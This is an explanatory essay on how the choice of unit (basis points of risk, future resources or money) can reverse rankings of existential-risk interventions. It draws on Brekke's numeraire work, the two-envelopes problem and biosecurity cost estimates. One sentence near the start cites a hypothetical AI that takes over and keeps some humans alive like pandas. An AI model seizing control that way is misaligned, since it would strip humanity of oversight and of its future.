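# Comparing ways to reduce existential risk: future resources or money as the unit of value

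## What has to be measured when ways to reduce existential risk are compared

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Existential risk is the probability that such a catastrophe happens within a stated period, such as the next hundred years. Governments, foundations and private donors pay for work that might lower this probability, from asteroid surveys and biosecurity to research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. Nobody has the money for all of it, so funders have to rank the options. To do that, they need a single unit of value, which economists call a numeraire, in which to add up and compare the benefits. People who work on existential risk use several units, which don't always favour the same projects.

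### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The two-part definition goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, and ÓhÉigeartaigh's review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) still uses nearly the same words. Extinction is the obvious case, but Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) lists others that could be about as bad. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never re-emerging. A totalitarian regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world. Climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support without making extinction happen sooner.

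*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research group Forethought, adds the example of an AI that takes over, creates a future of almost no value, and keeps some humans alive, much as humans have kept giant pandas. On Greaves's account, the human species could also disappear without a catastrophe, if *Homo sapiens* slowly evolved into another species that was just as intelligent and just as capable of a good life.

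In all these cases most of the loss lies in the future, which makes it hard to tell whether a catastrophe has occurred at all. Greaves imagines someone living just after a totalitarian takeover that looks permanent. The regime might still collapse in fifty years, and then the takeover would have been terrible without being existential. (Greaves also considers definitions that go by how bad the prospects look at the time, which avoid this difficulty.)

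### Why nobody can observe the effect of an intervention

Suppose that a grant lowers the risk for this century from 10% to 9.99%. If civilisation survives the century, that is almost no evidence that the grant worked, because civilisation would very probably have survived without it. If humanity goes extinct, nobody is left to draw a conclusion. Medical researchers deal with this kind of problem by running randomised trials, in which they give a drug to half of a large group of patients and compare the halves. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, an analysis that the charity evaluator SoGive commissioned, points out that there is only one world and nobody can make copies of it to test other strategies.

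Past frequencies are not much help either. As the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* notes, the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so there are no past events from which to calculate the odds. The risk from asteroids is easier to estimate because astronomers have traced the paths of 95% of those more than a kilometre across. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for an impact by an asteroid of that size in the coming century.

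Estimates of the existential risk from engineered pathogens vary widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review reports that the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie judge the risk "extremely low", while the philosopher Toby Ord puts it at 1 in 30 this century. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's own three models give results from about 2 in a million to 2 in 100 per century, a spread of more than ten thousand times. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) collects 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard, but there is no way to check them.

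Evaluators therefore have to estimate a project's effect on existential risk. They can trace the steps from the project to a safer world, assign a probability to each and multiply. They can also measure a more immediate effect. NunoSempere suggests, for instance, comparing people who barely got into a training fellowship with people who barely missed. This could show whether the fellowship changes careers, but evaluators would still have to guess how those careers affect humanity's survival. NunoSempere acknowledges that such an estimate may not convince anyone else, and that estimators who push it far enough may not believe it themselves.

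### Expected value

The standard way to value something that only might help is to calculate its expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If a town faces a 2% chance of a flood that would kill 500 people, the expected number of deaths is 2% of 500, or 10. A barrier that halves the chance of a flood therefore saves five lives in expectation. It may be a good use of the town's money even though, most likely, no flood will come and it will save nobody.

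The same arithmetic applies to existential risk, but with a smaller probability and a vastly larger outcome. Very small changes in risk can therefore matter a great deal to people who count future lives, and errors in the inputs have large effects on the result.

### Ten per cent of what, and over how long?

A claim that a project "cuts the risk by 10%" can refer to a relative or an absolute reduction. A relative reduction removes a fraction of the existing risk, while an absolute reduction is the number of percentage points by which the risk falls. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) gives the example of a 20% reduction, which can mean a relative fall from 10% to 8% or an absolute fall from 30% to 10%.

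People who compare projects often count in basis points to avoid confusing relative and absolute reductions in risk. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point (0.01%) of existential risk. Cutting a 10% risk by a tenth, to 9%, is a reduction of 100 basis points, while cutting a 1% risk by a tenth, to 0.9%, is a reduction of 10. Two charities could both truthfully advertise a one-tenth cut in the danger they work on, even if one reduced existential risk by ten times as much as the other.

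The amount of risk a project averts also depends on the period over which it is measured. If the risk is *r* in every century, the risk of at least one catastrophe over *N* centuries is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*. At 10% per century, the risk over three centuries is 27.1%. If a project lowers this century's risk to 9% and leaves the risk in the next two unchanged, the three-century risk falls to 26.3%. The project averts 100 basis points of risk this century but about 81 over three centuries, because a catastrophe it prevents this century may be followed by one in a later century.

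Over very long periods, even a tiny gain in the chance of survival can require a very large cut in the risk per century. Thorstad examines Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, assuming humanity could otherwise last another billion years on Earth. If the risk is constant, humanity has that small a chance of lasting the full billion years only if the risk per century is below about two in a million. Ord puts the risk for the present century at about one in six. Thorstad concludes that the cut Bostrom describes is colossal, though it sounds modest.

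How much this matters in practice depends on the level of risk after this century. Some longtermists believe that risk is high now but will soon drop to a permanently low level, a possibility Thorstad mostly leaves out. If they are right, a reduction in risk this century lowers long-run risk by almost as much. Either way, an estimate in basis points is incomplete unless it states the period it covers.

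### Cost-effectiveness, and the next dollar

Cost-effectiveness is benefit divided by cost. If the town's barrier costs $1 million, it saves five expected lives per million dollars. People often give the inverse, the cost per unit of benefit, which here is $200,000 per life. Thorstad cites the charity evaluator GiveWell's figure of about $5,000 per life for bed nets that protect against malaria.

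Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculated the cost per life-year of a $250 billion programme against biological catastrophes. They divided the cost by the product of the expected number of catastrophes per century (0.02), the years of human life that one catastrophe would destroy (10^16, or ten billion people for a million years), and the fraction of the risk that the programme would remove (1%). The result is 12.5 cents per life-year.

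Thorstad then changed the assumptions one at a time. Biological catastrophe isn't the only danger, so the people the programme saves may die out from something else. With a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to $50 per life-year. If the programme also lowers the risk only in the present century, the cost rises to $250. The budget and the quality of the work stay the same, so the whole two-thousandfold difference comes from the estimated benefit. The 20% is a pessimistic assumption, and at 1% per century the cost rises far less, but the example gives a fair idea of how far a cost-effectiveness figure can be relied on.

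A correct figure for a field's average effect may not show what additional money would do. The average effect is everything the field has achieved divided by everything it has spent, while the marginal effect is what the next dollar or person adds. Suppose a field has spent $100 million and averted 50 basis points of risk, an average of $2 million each. If the first $50 million went to the best ideas and averted 40 basis points, the second $50 million averted only 10, at $5 million each, and the next basis point will probably cost even more. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective* uses a model that assumes this pattern, in which spending lowers risk by less and less as the total grows. This is a sensible default, but it can fail. For example, a campaign two votes short of a majority may get more from its last dollar than from all the earlier ones.

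Donors need to know the marginal effect of a new grant, but they usually have only an average. NunoSempere, for example, estimates the average value of an AI safety researcher by dividing the risk that the whole AI safety community has averted among its members. To apply this average to a new grant, NunoSempere argues that MATS, a selective programme for new researchers, is probably at least as good as the community as a whole. That may be true, but it adds another judgement to an already rough estimate.

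### Money as a cost and money as a benefit

These comparisons use dollars to measure what a project costs, and can also use them to measure what it achieves.

Suppose a project costs $10 million and averts 2 basis points of existential risk. That is $5 million per basis point, with dollars measuring only the cost. To state the benefit in dollars too, somebody has to decide what a basis point is worth. The result is a valuation of the benefit, which nobody receives as cash, whereas the $10 million is actually spent. If a basis point is worth $20 million, the benefit is $40 million and the project looks excellent. If it is worth $1 million, the benefit is $2 million and the project looks like a waste.

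NunoSempere thinks that confusing a thing's value with its price has inflated the valuations of projects, and gives headphones as an example. A good pair was worth between $6,000 and $100,000 to NunoSempere in better mental health and productivity, but excellent headphones cost less than $500. Someone who pays $6,000 for them because they are "worth it" has made this mistake. Similarly, preventing a catastrophe may be worth an immense sum, but a donor with a limited budget should still look for whoever can do it most cheaply.

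*How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off* is a discussion of the price of a basis point among effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources). One contributor considered the extreme case of a guaranteed plan to solve AI risk for $100 trillion, and thought it would be worth some research but not something for the movement itself to fund.

There are still good reasons to state benefits in money. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* uses standard cost-benefit analysis, which states both costs and benefits in money, because Shulman and Thornley want an argument that democratic governments can use. Individuals also state benefits this way. In *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a first-year university student who was choosing a career estimated that one career would be worth a few million dollars a year in equivalent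 donations, meaning that the work would do about as much good as donating that amount. The student warns that the estimate is very sensitive to unknown inputs.

### A research grant and a policy campaign

Much of the disagreement over units comes to a head when a donor has to choose between research and policy.

A research grant in AI safety might support one doctoral student. NunoSempere estimates that a person in the field costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year. For the grant to lower existential risk, the student has to produce a correct and useful result that nobody else would soon have produced, and the people who build AI systems then have to adopt it.

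A policy campaign pays staff to change what a government does by drafting bills, briefing legislators and rallying supporters. For the campaign to work, the law has to pass, officials have to enforce it, later governments have to keep it, and it has to make the catastrophe less likely. A campaign can fail in a single vote, whereas a research project nearly always produces a paper, though the paper may not make anyone safer.

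Donors do consider research and advocacy together. *Where I am donating in 2024* puts Palisade, a research group, on the same shortlist as the Center for AI Policy and PauseAI US, which work on legislation and public campaigning. The post also marks some organisations as good but not short of funds, and such an organisation may have little use for the next dollar. *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, which Dickens wrote for the research group Rethink Priorities, covers 34 areas of work and 77 organisations and aims to find where another dollar or full-time worker would reduce risk the most. It finds that policy advocacy aimed at getting measures implemented is neglected.

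A donor dividing money between research and campaigns has to compare papers with laws, however different they are. Someone who gives $800,000 to research and $200,000 to a campaign has in effect judged that moving another dollar from one to the other would not help, and an even split implies the same kind of judgement. NunoSempere suggests measures such as quality-adjusted papers or policy engagements, which may work well enough for comparing one research group with another. But to say how many papers are worth as much as one law, the donor needs a unit that applies to both.

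### Three candidate units

One candidate is the probability of catastrophe averted, in basis points. It stays close to what most of this work is for.

Another measure is the share of future resources that a project secures, meaning the fraction of all the matter and energy that civilisation could eventually reach and use.

The remaining candidate is money, used as a measure of benefit. The value of a project's results is then the amount of money that would be equally good to have, or that a donor or government would give up to get them.

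The choice of unit matters because projects do more than change the probability of a single catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* splits the effect of an action into a change in the probability of catastrophe and a change in how good the future is if no catastrophe comes. A count of basis points leaves out the second change, so a project that ranks first in basis points can rank lower in another unit. If every project only changed the probability of the same catastrophe, the choice would hardly matter, since twice the basis points would mean twice the expected resources and, at a fixed price per basis point, twice the money.

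## How a change of unit can reverse a ranking

Projects rank in the same order in either of two units if the exchange rate between the units is fixed and known. Suppose $1 million always secures 5 millionths of future resources. A project that secures 20 millionths is then worth $4 million, and one that secures 15 millionths is worth $3 million. The order stays the same because every figure is divided by 5.

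Uncertainty about the projects themselves doesn't matter. A project with an even chance of securing 40 millionths or nothing secures 20 millionths in expectation. A donor values that at $4 million whether they convert to dollars before or after averaging.

The order of these steps matters once the exchange rate is also uncertain. How much a marginal dollar secures depends on how hard catastrophes are to prevent and how many good projects other funders have left unfunded, and nobody knows either precisely.

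### An example with two worlds

Suppose a donor can make only one of two grants, one for research and one for policy, that cost the same. The donor thinks two states of the world are equally likely. In world A, a marginal $1 million secures 10 millionths of future resources, and in world B it secures only 1 millionth. (All the numbers here are invented.) The research grant would secure 10 millionths in A and 4 in B, while the policy grant would secure 16 in A and 1 in B.

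To express these benefits in money, the donor works out how many dollars would produce the same benefit in the same world. Research is worth $1 million in world A and $4 million in world B, where money achieves little.

| | World A | World B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marginal $1 million, in millionths | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Research, in millionths | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Policy, in millionths | 16 | 1 | 8.5 |
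| Research, in dollars | $1 million | $4 million | $2.5 million |
| Policy, in dollars | $1.6 million | $1 million | $1.3 million |

Policy ranks above research when value is measured in resources (8.5 to 7) but below it when value is measured in money ($1.3 million to $2.5 million). The donor's beliefs about the projects and the world are the same in both cases.

Policy is better in world A and research is better in world B, whether the donor counts in future resources or money. The two units give different rankings only when the donor averages across the worlds. In resources, policy leads by 6 millionths in A and research leads by 3 millionths in B, so policy comes out ahead at even odds. In money, research comes out ahead, because policy's lead converts to only $0.6 million in A, where resources are cheap, while research's lead converts to $3 million in B.

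Stating benefits in dollars therefore gives extra weight to worlds where a dollar achieves little. A millionth of future resources counts ten times as much in world B as in world A. A donor who thinks the two worlds equally likely but averages the dollar figures will rank projects exactly like someone who averages the resources and thinks world B ten times as likely as world A, which is a probability of about 91% for B.

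### The average of a ratio

If a project secures *X* and $1 million secures *k*, the project is worth *X*/*k* million dollars in each world. The $2.5 million for research is the average of this ratio across worlds. Dividing the average *X* by the average *k* instead gives $1.27 million for research (7/5.5) and $1.55 million for policy (8.5/5.5). Policy is ahead again, by the same proportion as in resources, because both averages are divided by the same number.

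The two calculations generally give different answers, and even the exchange rate depends on which unit is averaged. On average, $1 million secures 5.5 millionths, which works out to $0.18 million per millionth. But a millionth costs $0.1 million in A and $1 million in B, which averages $0.55 million, about three times as much.

To see which figure a donor should act on, suppose somebody offers $2 million in cash in place of the research grant. A donor who values the grant at $2.5 million will refuse. If the cash would go to the marginal project in whichever world turns out to be real, $2 million secures 20 millionths in A and 2 in B, an average of 11, against 7 for the research. Refusing therefore loses 4 millionths in expectation, and the donor should accept any offer above $1.27 million.

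A donor can still use dollar figures by weighting each world's dollars by what they secure there. Research is worth $1 million in A, where each million secures 10 units, and $4 million in B, where each million secures 1. Its weighted values are therefore 10 and 4, which average 7. Policy is worth $1.6 million in A and $1 million in B, so its weighted values are 16 and 1, which average 8.5. The weighting only undoes the earlier division, but it is useful when an evaluator has stated benefits in money from the start. It requires separate figures for each world, so the donor cannot make the correction if the evaluator reports only the averages of $2.5 million for research and $1.3 million for policy.

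An uncertain exchange rate doesn't always reverse a ranking. If one project is better in every world, it ranks higher in any unit. The ranking also holds if the projects' results are independent of the exchange rate. If research had secured 7 millionths in both worlds and policy 8.5 in both, the dollar averages would have been $3.85 million and $4.68 million, which are inflated but in the right order. A reversal requires the projects' results to vary with the exchange rate in different ways. Here policy does sixteen times as well in A as in B, and research only two and a half times as well.

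When projects do differ like this, a modest difference in what a dollar achieves in each world can reverse the ranking. With these two projects, research ranks higher in dollars once a dollar achieves more than twice as much in world A as in world B, and a twofold uncertainty is tiny by the standards of this field. The two worlds don't have to be equally likely, because the units give different rankings whenever the probability of world A is between one third and five sixths.

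A foundation could easily make the same mistake without writing down any worlds. Suppose it asks two advisers how many dollars each grant is worth to it and averages their answers. If one adviser believes in world A and the other in world B, the averages will be $2.5 million for research and $1.3 million for policy, and the adviser who thinks a dollar does less good will have dominated the result.

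### The same reversal across people

Economists came across this problem when adding up values across people instead of across worlds. A cost-benefit analysis of a public project usually subtracts what the project costs each person from what they would pay for it, then adds up the results. Brekke (1993), in *Do Cost-Benefit Analyses favour Environmentalists?*, asked what happens if the analyst adds up units of environmental quality instead of money.

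In Brekke's example, a project costs each of two people one unit of money and improves the environment by one unit. The materialist cares 100 times as much about a unit of money as about a unit of environmental quality, and the environmentalist has the opposite preference. Measured in money, the materialist loses 0.99 and the environmentalist gains 99, for an average of about +49. Measured in environmental units, the materialist loses 99 and the environmentalist gains 0.99, for an average of about −49. The project would pass in money even if only 1% of the population were environmentalists, and it would fail in environmental units even if 99% were.

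Brekke (1997), in *The numeraire matters in cost-benefit analysis*, gives the general rule that the less a person values the unit, the more units it takes to express their gain or loss, and the more weight they get in the total. Measuring in money therefore favours the people who value money least. The environmentalist is like world B, where an extra dollar does little good, so every benefit converts into a large number of dollars.

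The effect can be large with real data. Brekke's 1993 paper used a survey in which 1,852 people said what they would pay to halve the air pollution from cars. The average was 685 kroner, so the project is worthwhile at up to 685 kroner per person when measured in money, but only up to 31 kroner when measured in environmental units. Medin, Nyborg and Bateman (1998) showed in *The Assumption of Equal Marginal Utility of Income* that the ratio between two such limits equals people's average willingness to pay multiplied by the average of its inverse. If one person would pay 1,000 kroner and another 10, the limit is 505 kroner in money and about 20 in environmental units. Medin, Nyborg and Bateman applied the formula to 18 groups of respondents from seven surveys and again found that the choice of unit changed the results dramatically.

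The 31 kroner figure, however, depends heavily on how we treat the 277 people in the survey who said they would pay nothing. If even one of them meant it, the limit in environmental units would fall to zero, because no improvement could compensate that person for any cost. Brekke assumed that these people would really have paid a little. Donors who average in dollars have the reverse problem. If there is any chance of a world in which extra money secures nothing, a project that secures something there has infinite dollar value.

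*Accounting for the distribution of benefits & costs in benefit-cost analysis* (Hammitt, 2020) shows that a change of unit can also reverse a choice between two policies. In Hammitt's case, a richer group will pay more for a year of life than a poorer group. Suppose the richer group would pay $200,000 for a life-year and the poorer group $50,000. A clinic for the poorer group adds 2 life-years, a clinic for the richer group adds 1, and either clinic would cost each group $75,000. In dollars, the richer group's clinic has a net benefit of $50,000 and the poorer group's has a net loss of $50,000. In life-years, with each group's costs converted at the rate it would pay, the poorer group's clinic has a net gain of 0.125 and the richer group's has a net loss of 0.875.

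Hammitt notes that the unit would make no difference if people could trade everything freely, because everyone would exchange money for life-years at the same market price. People can't sell each other years of life, so the rates at which they would make that exchange still differ.

### Weights, and the replies to Brekke

The usual defence of adding up money is that a positive total means the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Brekke (1993) objects that a project without such payments may hurt people, and that if the payments are easy to arrange, the government should arrange them. The defence is even weaker for a donor facing two possible worlds. Research has its large dollar advantage in world B, where dollars do little, and the donor can't move that advantage to world A without finding someone to take a bet on which world is real.

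Drèze and Johansson both replied to Brekke in 1998. In *Distribution matters in cost-benefit analysis*, Drèze accepted that an unweighted sum can depend on the unit and took this as one more reason not to use unweighted sums. Drèze saw no plausible alternative to using distributional weights, which means multiplying each person's gain or loss by a number for how much it matters before adding them up. In *Does the choice of numeraire matter in cost-benefit analysis?*, Johansson argued that a properly conducted analysis gives the same answer in every unit. But Johansson conceded that such an analysis requires the marginal social utility of income (how much society gains when a particular person gets a little more money), which nobody can observe.

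One can check both replies on Brekke's example. A unit of money is worth 100 to the materialist and 1 to the environmentalist. With these weights, the materialist's loss of 0.99 becomes 99, the environmentalist's gain stays at 99, and the total is zero. In environmental units the weights are 1 and 100, and the total is again zero. On these weights the project is neither good nor bad, and the +49 and −49 came entirely from the choice of unit.

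But the calculation assumes that the materialist's 100 and the environmentalist's 100 represent the same amount of wellbeing, which nobody can observe. Brekke concluded from this in 1993 that neither unit is correct. Using money is a convention that happens to favour one group, and it makes little sense to call it biased without a correct answer to compare it with.

Several economists have proposed life-years or happiness as a fairer unit than money. Fleurbaey and Hammitt (2024), in *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights?*, argue that unweighted willingness to pay produces contradictions in any unit. Its rankings may not be transitive, meaning that option A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C. A series of approved improvements can then lead back to the starting point.

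In their simplest case, two people with identical preferences swap situations. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Ann has $20,000 a year and expects to live another 40 years, while Bob has $80,000 a year and expects another 20. Both value a life at annual income multiplied by remaining years. After the swap, Ann could give up $40,000 a year and be as well off as before, since $40,000 for 20 years is worth the same to her as $20,000 for 40. Bob would need an extra $20,000 a year to be as well off as he was. Ann's $40,000 is more than Bob's $20,000, so the swap counts as an improvement. By the same calculation, swapping back also counts as an improvement, even though it returns both people to where they started.

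The problem arises because each step measures gains and losses from a different starting point. Economists have tried a stricter test that also measures how much money people would accept to forgo the change. This rules out cycles between two situations, but Fleurbaey and Hammitt construct a cycle of three situations in which every step passes the test. Giving Ann a permanently higher weight than Bob doesn't solve the problem in general either, because the weights have to change when people's circumstances do.

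In their method, each person's weight is the value society places on an increase in that person's wellbeing, multiplied by how much one more unit of the numeraire adds to that wellbeing. Switching from money to life-years changes only the second factor and the willingness to pay. For small projects, these changes cancel out, so the ranking stays the same. The 10 and the 1 that restored the ranking in the two-world example are weights of this kind.

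The donor has two advantages over the economist. First, what a dollar secures in each world is a fact about the world, though a very uncertain one, whereas the economist has to decide how much Ann's wellbeing matters compared with Bob's. Second, as long as no project changes what a dollar secures, averaging dollars across worlds gives a transitive ranking, so the donor won't rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. The ranking is still flawed, because it is the one a person with the wrong probabilities would reach.

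### The two-envelopes problem

The two-envelope problem in philosophy is a simpler version of the same puzzle. Somebody puts money in one envelope and twice as much in another, shuffles them and lets a player choose one. If the chosen envelope contains *x*, the other contains either 2*x* or *x*/2, with equal probability, so it seems to be worth 1.25*x* on average and the player should switch. But the same argument would also support switching if the player had chosen the other envelope.

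If the amounts are $10 and $20, a player holding $10 gains $10 by switching and a player holding $20 loses $10, so switching gains nothing on average. The mistake in the argument was to average the two cases as if *x* were a fixed amount, when it was $10 in one case and $20 in the other.

Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, describes the error as a bad decision rule. The player divides the amount in the other envelope by the amount in the chosen one, averages this ratio and switches if the result is above 1. If the average amounts are finite, a sound rule is to divide the average amount in the other envelope by the average amount in the chosen one, which gives exactly 1.

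Ackermans also shows that a unit can vary without causing an error. If the player measures each envelope as a fraction of the total in both, each correctly comes out at half the total on average. This works because the total has the same expected size whether the chosen envelope is the larger or the smaller one. The expected amount in the chosen envelope differs between those two cases, and the benefit of a marginal $1 million in the two-world example differs between the worlds, at 10 in one and 1 in the other.

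The puzzle becomes harder when the uncertainty is about morality. Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, imagines a choice between sparing one human from pain and sparing two elephants. If every animal's pain counts equally, helping the elephants is twice as good. If pain counts in proportion to the number of neurons, helping them is half as good, since on an old estimate an elephant has about a quarter as many neurons as a human. With even odds between these views, helping the elephants is worth 1.25 times as much as helping the human on average. But if the unit is the value of helping the two elephants, helping the human is worth either 0.5 or 2, which averages 1.25, so helping the human now ranks higher.

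Tomasik thinks the puzzle has a solution if the uncertainty is factual. Suppose a person cares only about a certain kind of brain activity, knows how much of it a human has, and doesn't know whether two elephants have half as much or twice as much. The human is worth 1, the elephants are worth either 0.5 or 2, and their average of 1.25 is correct. The reverse calculation is wrong, as it was with the envelopes, because it treats the elephants' value as fixed when it isn't.

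Two moral theories share no quantity that can be held fixed. Multiplying all of a theory's values by 1,000 doesn't change any choice it recommends, so those values have no natural scale. If we multiply the neuron theory's values this way, the expected value is 500.5 for the human and 251 for the elephants, and there is no basis for calling this scale less correct than the original. Tomasik concludes that expected values can't settle the matter. He prefers to imagine a parliament in which the moral views bargain and divide the money between them.

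St. Jules (2024), in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, began as a sceptic of the same kind and changed his mind. He discusses a case from the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky in which a chicken is equally likely to matter 1% as much as a human or not at all. If we fix the human's value at 1, a chicken is worth 0.5% as much on average, and a grant that helps 300,000 chickens beats one that helps 1,000 people. If we fix the chicken's value instead, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number of them, and the grant that helps people ranks far higher.

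St. Jules argues for holding the value of human experience fixed, because people know how bad pain is from having felt it. If scientists found that the brain has 86 billion neurons rather than the 100 billion they had thought, nobody's headache would matter any less. People don't know how far other animals have similar experiences, but that is a question of fact. Much of what looked like moral uncertainty is then factual uncertainty, which Tomasik agrees has a solution.

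St. Jules acknowledges that the argument has limits. People are also unsure how different parts of their own welfare compare, for example whether a pain matters twice as much as a frustrated wish or half as much. This uncertainty creates a new two-envelopes problem with two human units, and he sees little reason to fix one rather than the other. For such cases he falls back on methods like the parliament.

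Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, uses a similar argument to defend Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much different animals matter. A good objection in the comments is that an alien who reasoned this way would use its own welfare as the fixed unit and conclude that humans matter more on average than aliens, while humans would conclude that aliens matter more. Lukas Finnveden added that a person with no memory of any experience ought to be indifferent between humans and aliens, yet could predict that they would favour aliens once they had felt something. Somebody could make money by trading with them before and after that experience.

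Shiller and St. Jules reply that the human and the alien have different evidence, since each knows only its own experience from the inside. They add that no human is ever in the position of the person without memories. Their reply explains how the human and the alien could disagree, but it seems less convincing when each knows that the other is reasoning in the same way.

### What carries over to an uncertain exchange rate

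The donor in the two-world example has one goal, to secure future resources, but doesn't know how much a dollar secures. This uncertainty is factual, so Tomasik's claim that there is no solution doesn't apply, but St. Jules's remedy does. The donor should fix the unit whose value is the same in every world and convert everything into it before averaging. The alien objection doesn't apply here, because two donors who share this goal will fix the same unit, and neither can appeal to private experiences.

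A list of possible exchange rates isn't enough to do this. Shiller gives the example of a tuberculosis charity and a lead poisoning charity. A perfectly reliable source reports that a donation to the tuberculosis charity does either ten times or half as much good as one to the lead charity, with equal probability. If the good done by the tuberculosis charity is fixed at 1, the lead charity does 0.1 or 2, an average of 1.05, and is slightly better. If the lead charity is fixed at 1, the tuberculosis charity does 10 or 0.5, an average of 5.25, and is much better. The donor has to know which charity's value would be different if the ratio turned out to be ten. Similarly, learning that a basis point may be worth ten times as many dollars as people thought doesn't help much without knowing whether the basis point would be worth more or the dollar less.

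Tomasik's difficulty returns if donors are unsure what to value. A donor might be unsure whether only the long-term future matters or only people alive today do. Treating future resources as having a constant value doesn't solve this problem, because they are worth almost nothing on the second view. Better estimates of what a dollar secures won't help this donor either.

Even with a single goal, fixing resources as the unit assumes that a millionth of them is equally good in both worlds, or at least that its value is unrelated to the exchange rate. Value might also not rise in proportion to resources. Suppose a millionth were ten times as good in world B as in world A. A marginal $1 million would then do the same amount of good in both worlds, so the dollar would be the right unit to fix. If a millionth counts as 1 in A and 10 in B, research is worth 10 in A and 40 in B, an average of 25,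 and policy is worth 16 and 10, an average of 13. This matches the ranking in dollars, 2.5 to 1.3, which would be correct in this case.

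## Probability of catastrophe averted as the unit

Reducing existential risk by one basis point is worth more if humanity has a long future ahead than if it has a short one, so the unit's value varies between worlds, as the dollar's did in the two-world example. But donors who disagree about the size of the future can often still use the unit to rank projects together, which is its great advantage.

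Beckstead, Singer and Wage describe two views that donors might hold. One is that the worst part of extinction is the loss of all future generations. The other is that bringing new people into existence is no benefit, so only people who are alive or already going to exist count. For people alive now, *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* estimates that 247 billion life-years would be lost if everyone died tomorrow, because 7.6 billion people have an average of 32.5 years left. Counting future generations, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) put the loss at about 10^16 life-years in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. Averting a basis point of extinction risk is then worth about 25 million life-years to a donor who counts only people alive now, and about a trillion to one who also counts future generations. But both donors will choose a grant that averts 3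 basis points over one that averts 2 at the same cost.

The two donors agree only if they count basis points of risk reduction over the next few decades. A donor who counts only people alive today gains almost nothing from a lower risk in the 2120s, when nearly all of them will be dead.

Basis points also measure something close to what a project is trying to change. Someone assessing a vaccine stockpile has to estimate how much it lowers the chance of a catastrophic pandemic. To state the benefit in life-years, they also have to estimate how many people would otherwise have lived and for how long. Similarly, Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, measures the cost of each unit of risk reduction to avoid putting a dollar value on lives, since the usual values may not suit a global catastrophe. Estimates are difficult even without these extra steps, and AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction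 risk mitigation* puts the annual cost of averting one basis point anywhere between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion.

### From probability to life-years

A donor can't use basis points alone to choose between funding asteroid detection and funding a hospital, because comparing the two requires converting probabilities into lives or life-years.

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, did this for a hypothetical system to find and deflect asteroids. The system would cost $20 billion and remove half the risk of an extinction-level impact. Matheny assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted, which makes 1.6 × 10^16 life-years. The answer was $2.50 per life-year, which implies a risk of about one in a million this century. Removing half of that risk saves 8 billion life-years in expectation,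 and $20 billion divided by 8 billion is $2.50. (Millett and Snyder-Beattie quote the cost as $1 billion, but that would give about 12 cents.)

The same system averts only 0.005 basis points, so it costs $4 trillion per basis point. It looks cheap per life-year only because Matheny assumes such a large future. Newberry later updated the estimate in *How cost effective are efforts to detect Near Earth Objects*, using newer data on the risk and the record of real detection programmes.

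Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion programme would bring human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards. The World Bank expected such improvements to prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use a much lower figure, 1%, for the reduction in extinction risk because anyone trying to end humanity would probably design a disease to defeat medicine.

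They estimated the size of that risk in three ways. The first was an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100 and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would. For the second, they scaled up a risk assessment of American laboratory work on dangerous viruses to cover deliberate misuse and the rest of the world. They then assumed that one in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics would be existential, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

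The third method extrapolates from past attacks and wars, in which the number of deaths roughly follows a power law. For chemical and biological terrorism, attacks that kill ten times as many people are about a third as common, so about one attack in 70,000 would kill more than five billion people. If there is one attack a year, and one in ten attacks that large leads to extinction, the risk of extinction is 1.4 in a million per year.

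| Method | Extinction risk per century | Cost per life-year | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $125 billion to $5 trillion |
| Laboratory risks | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $31 trillion to $1,600 trillion |
| Past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $18 trillion to $50 trillion |

The last column is the cost per life-year multiplied by a trillion, since one basis point of 10^16 life-years is a trillion life-years. For comparison, Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated that the same programme would cost at least $250,000 per life-year if it prevented only biological disasters that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people. By their estimates, reducing extinction risk is at least a hundred times more cost-effective, even on the least favourable of the three methods.

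This lead depends heavily on benefits in the distant future. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discounted benefits by 5% for each year of delay, the cost per life-year rose to between $1,300 and $52,000 with the survey's risk estimates, and as high as $16 million with the laboratory estimates. Health systems in rich countries usually consider anything under $100,000 per life-year reasonable.

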